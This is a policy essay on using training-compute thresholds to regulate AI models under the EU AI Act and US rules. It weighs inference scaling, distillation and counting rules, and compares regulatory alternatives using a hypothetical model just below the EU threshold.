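
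According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

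The American rules require less. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. SB 53 requires developers above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish information about their models and report serious incidents. Those that also exceed the law's revenue threshold must publish a safety framework. The revenue threshold exempts small companies from the framework requirement, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that has no product yet.

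### What counts towards the EU total

A threshold needs rules on what to count. As a general rule, the European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. By the same logic, reinforcement-learning attempts count even when they earn no reward.

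The guidelines leave out the training of reward models and of the parent models used in distillation, as well as safety testing, failed experiments and the generation of publicly available synthetic data. Epoch AI notes that the American order, by contrast, added up pre-training and post-training and ignored all synthetic data.

These choices determine whether the 70-billion-parameter student in the earlier example exceeds the EU threshold. Its own training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but running its teacher over the training text brings the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The guidelines don't mention this step by name, but it should count under the general rule. The teacher's own training does not count. It would bring the total to 5.5 × 10²⁵.

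Providers must estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts. If they expect to cross the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. The estimate may be wrong by up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Outsiders' estimates are much less precise, so they will rarely be able to show that a developer near the threshold has miscounted.

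A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold looks too lenient for reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's reasoning training used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training, so a different company could have done it and stayed below the threshold, despite the large gain in capability. The Commission calls the threshold indicative and will still judge individual cases.

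### A first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the main case for these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and argue that it should serve only as an initial filter. Crossing a threshold should trigger notification and closer study, and the results should determine what the developer has to do. Some false alarms are acceptable if the filter misses few dangerous models.

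Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changeable to support rules based on compute thresholds. She also thinks regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She noted that no deployed model then met the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI has since estimated that Grok 3 and Grok 4 both exceed it.

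Training compute separates very large models from very small ones well, which is most of what a filter has to do, but it is a poor way to separate models near the threshold. Given the spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues measured, a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP has only about a 54% chance of outscoring one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same developer in the same period. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest against laws that impose heavy duties on every model above a compute threshold, and weaker against laws that use the threshold only to select models for closer review.

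### Up or down

Critics of the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold agree that it is out of date but disagree about whether to raise or lower it. When the EU was drafting the Act, 10²⁵ FLOP was close to the frontier. GPT-4 had used about twice that amount of training compute, whereas Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold.

A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise with frontier training compute, which grows about fivefold a year. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, it would reach 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP after three years, more compute than any known training run has used. If the threshold is instead meant to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, it should fall as algorithms improve. At a gain of 3× to 10× a year, it would drop to between 10²² and 4 × 10²³ FLOP over the same three years.

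The wording of the EU AI Act supports raising the training compute threshold as models improve. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this level is not fixed. But a model that can help someone cause serious harm does not become safer when a more capable one is released.

France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the law. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. But in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and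 tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). No change since then is known.

### Ord's argument from inference

In February 2025, Ord raised an objection to training-compute thresholds that changing the number wouldn't answer. The thresholds rely on a model's capability being settled when training ends. If users can raise it by spending more on inference, a model below the threshold may do what lawmakers expected only from models above it.

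He offered a rule of thumb for the size of this effect, in powers of ten:

effective training compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute.

For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that then receives 10,000 times the usual inference, this gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. Few people could afford that much inference for every question, but someone with a few important tasks might use even more. Adding inference to the legal total would not solve the problem, in his view, because the law would then have to regulate particular uses of a model instead of the model itself.

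The main limit on this argument is that performance levels off as inference compute increases. Ord acknowledged that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much inference might waste most of it. He expected performance to level off only at higher amounts of compute as developers found better ways to use it, and pointed out that o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

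In the February version of his paper, Ord (2025) said that inference scaling threatened to break governance by training compute. In the October version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, he said only that it complicates the strategy, and that regulators need not abandon thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. This is a good defence of thresholds that aim to cover the frontier. It doesn't help a regulator who worries about a fixed level of danger, since extra inference can also bring models below the threshold to that level.

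Ord's other argument concerns inference during training. A developer could use a large inference budget to get better answers from a model, train a new model to produce those answers directly, and repeat, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. He calls this *iterated distillation and amplification*. It might improve language models quickly or stall after a few rounds. Ord noted in October that no laboratory had yet made it work for these models.

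He expects the compute used in this process to count under the EU's rules. That is true if the developer keeps training the same weights. But the rules exempt a parent model's compute, which leaves a gap when the developer trains a new model instead. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, spends 2 × 10²⁴ on generating private examples with it and uses another 6 × 10²⁴ to train a new model on them. Only 8 × 10²⁴ counts towards the new model's total. After five such rounds, the company has used 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but none of its models has crossed the 10²⁵ threshold.

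Ord also warns that outsiders may not hear about such a model, because the Act's oversight begins when a company places it on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines reduce this problem by calling for notification before training is complete and by counting some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as use in processes essential to a service the company sells. A company that kept a model for its own research could still stay outside the rules.

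### Three problems with counting FLOP

Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team reach a similar conclusion about training compute. They object that some compute adds far more capability than other compute, that compute totals omit important stages, and that a model's abilities in use depend on more than its training.

The same amount of compute can produce very different gains depending on how it is used. OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute, yet the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. Part of the gain came from o1's longer answers, but an unweighted compute total would still barely distinguish the two models.

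Compute totals can omit a lot when a model is distilled from another. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The totals can also omit reward models. OpenAI researchers partly credited theirs for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The last objection applies to tools and software as well as inference budgets. Claude Code, for instance, makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by giving them access to files and other programs, but a count of training FLOP doesn't reflect this improvement.

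Epoch AI thinks regulators can't keep compute thresholds up to date just by adjusting them from time to time. That could work if better pre-training algorithms were the only change, but developers also keep changing which stages they use, and nobody knows how those stages combine. Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. It also suggests better compute metrics, broader evaluations, and rules for particular applications or for whole organisations.

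### The proposed limits of 10²² and 10²⁴

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extreme danger, proposes much lower thresholds. Its draft international agreement would halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

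These limits are low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agreement would have prohibited it. At the prices and utilisation assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1–2 million and one of 10²² FLOP about $10,000–$20,000. Eight H100 chips could do the smaller run in about five weeks, so inspectors would have to track quite small groups of chips.

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in MIRI's governance programme, examined whether inference scaling would make such limits ineffective. He finds Ord's argument about deployed models weaker than it first appeared. Among the models released in each half-year he studied, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. He concludes that training compute still caps what inference can achieve.

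His reply depends entirely on the plateaus, because his exchange rate roughly agrees with Ord's. If each tenfold saving in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference, then making up a thousandfold difference takes about 16,000 times as much, compared with 10,000 in Ord's example. He and Ord therefore differ only over whether a model can make use of that much inference.

The paper's evidence on this point is limited. It comes mainly from science, mathematics and long-document benchmarks, with one run per model and setting. Ruiloba Portilla notes that it doesn't cover making repeated attempts and selecting the best, which is one of the main ways to use a very large budget. His data also show that the largest useful token budget has generally grown over time. In AISI's hacking tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The reply is therefore more convincing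 for exam questions than for cyber attacks, where a program can often check whether an attempt has worked.

He accepts that iterated distillation remains a challenge. The growing use of overtrained models and falling prices make synthetic data cheaper to generate. The cost of running the Artificial Analysis index at a fixed score fell at a median rate of 73× a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give rates from 27× to 32,000×. Iterated distillation is therefore becoming affordable, but public data are not enough to tell whether any company is using it. He recommends keeping training-compute thresholds and adjusting them as inference scaling develops.

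### A model just below the line

A hypothetical model, Linden, helps compare the alternatives. Training it took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the EU's count, and it has 70 billion active parameters. A small company has released Linden's weights under a free licence. One user wants to find an exploitable flaw in a widely used program. Each attempt uses 50 million tokens and has a 0.1% chance of finding one, and the user can check each result on a private copy of the program.

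Ten attempts have a 1% chance of producing at least one success, but 10,000 independent attempts are almost certain to produce one. At AISI's average of about $10 for an attempt of this length, the 10,000 attempts would cost the user about $100,000.

| Approach | Effect on Linden | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Present EU threshold | Misses it, unless the Commission designates it | Any capable model that nobody has examined |
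| Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP | Catches it | The same problem at 9 × 10²³ |
| Lower threshold for reasoning models only | Catches it if it has reasoning training | Reasoning training that others add later |
| Broader count of training compute | Depends on how the developer trained it | Efficient models with few uncounted stages |
| Duties tied to the developer's size | Misses it | Small companies and open weights |
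| Reports of total inference capacity | Misses it | Large budgets for a few tasks |
| Capability tests at several budgets | Can catch it | Models that nobody has a reason to test |

Under the present rules, Linden is a general-purpose model without presumed systemic risk. Because it has a free licence and was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer doesn't have to keep the technical documentation that the AI Office could request from others. The Commission could designate the model, perhaps after an alert from its scientific panel, but someone would first have to notice what Linden can do. As Ord notes, the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to take inference compute into account. This requirement doesn't apply to Linden's developer, although large inference budgets matter most for models like Linden.

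*A lower threshold* would cover Linden, along with many models that pose little risk. How low it should go depends heavily on how much extra inference models can use before their performance levels off. To cover any model that could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model by using more inference, the threshold would have to be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP at Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate if models can use 100 times the normal inference, and about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP if they can use 10,000 times. These figures extrapolate a long way from a rough exchange rate.

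To cover fewer models, Ord suggests that the law could keep a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training for all models and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for those with post-training for long reasoning. He concedes that this makes the boundary less clear. Developers of open-weight models could also easily avoid the lower threshold by leaving the reasoning training to someone else. Under the EU's one-third rule, another company could add almost 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to Linden and would not normally become its provider. The combined total would be nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and neither company would clearly have to notify the Commission.

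*Broader counting* helps only if the developer used the stages that the law now ignores. The EU already counts reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, so Linden's 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP includes both. A reward model that took another 1.5 × 10²⁴ would put it above the threshold. Counting the training of a large teacher model would add much more, but a developer that distils from another company's model may not know that figure. Including these stages is worthwhile because it would close the gap for repeated distillation, but it wouldn't make FLOP a better measure of what Linden can do with a large budget.

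Including inference in the total wouldn't help either. The user's 10,000 attempts use 500 billion tokens and about 7 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the extra compute for attention. That is less than 1% of Linden's training compute.

*Duties tied to the developer* don't require a precise definition of training compute, and they can cover models that a company uses internally, including a chain of models that each stay below a threshold. For this reason, Ord thinks the risk of secret progress strengthens the case for them. But they may not help with Linden, because it comes from a small company and its most dangerous user may have no connection with the developer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine a revenue test with a compute threshold, so they would not cover Linden even if a large company had trained it.

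*Reporting of aggregate inference capacity* would let a government see who can run AI on a large scale, which would help it plan and estimate how much work AI could take over. The closest American precedent is the revoked order's clause on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Linden's user needs far less capacity. At 10% utilisation, the 10,000 attempts would take about 200,000 chip-hours, roughly what OpenAI's whole fleet provided in seven minutes at the end of 2025. The user could also spread the attempts over several providers, because inference doesn't need one large data centre.

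*Capability tests at several stated budgets* are the only approach here that measures the danger directly. A single low-budget test would make Linden look safe, so an evaluator could test it at 1, 10 and 100 million tokens per attempt, report the scores separately, and check whether they were still rising at the largest budget. The report should also state which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and whether it could check its own work.

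Even good tests can miss a task that a model completes in only 0.1% of attempts. An evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, which would cost around $30,000 for one task and over $2 million for a set of 71 like AISI's. Testing every general-purpose model this thoroughly would be wasteful, so regulators still need a cheap way to decide which models to test. A training-compute threshold can do that if it is low enough to leave a margin for extra inference compute and if crossing it leads only to notification and a first round of tests. Heavier duties could then depend on the results.

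The EU could already move in this direction, since the Act lets the Commission designate models based on their capabilities and add benchmarks to its criteria. Ord notes that California could not do the same under SB 53. However, capability tests were not an immediate priority in Brussels. According to the internal note that LexisNexis describes, the EU put off work on the criteria for systemic risk in 2026 but kept its review of the compute threshold.
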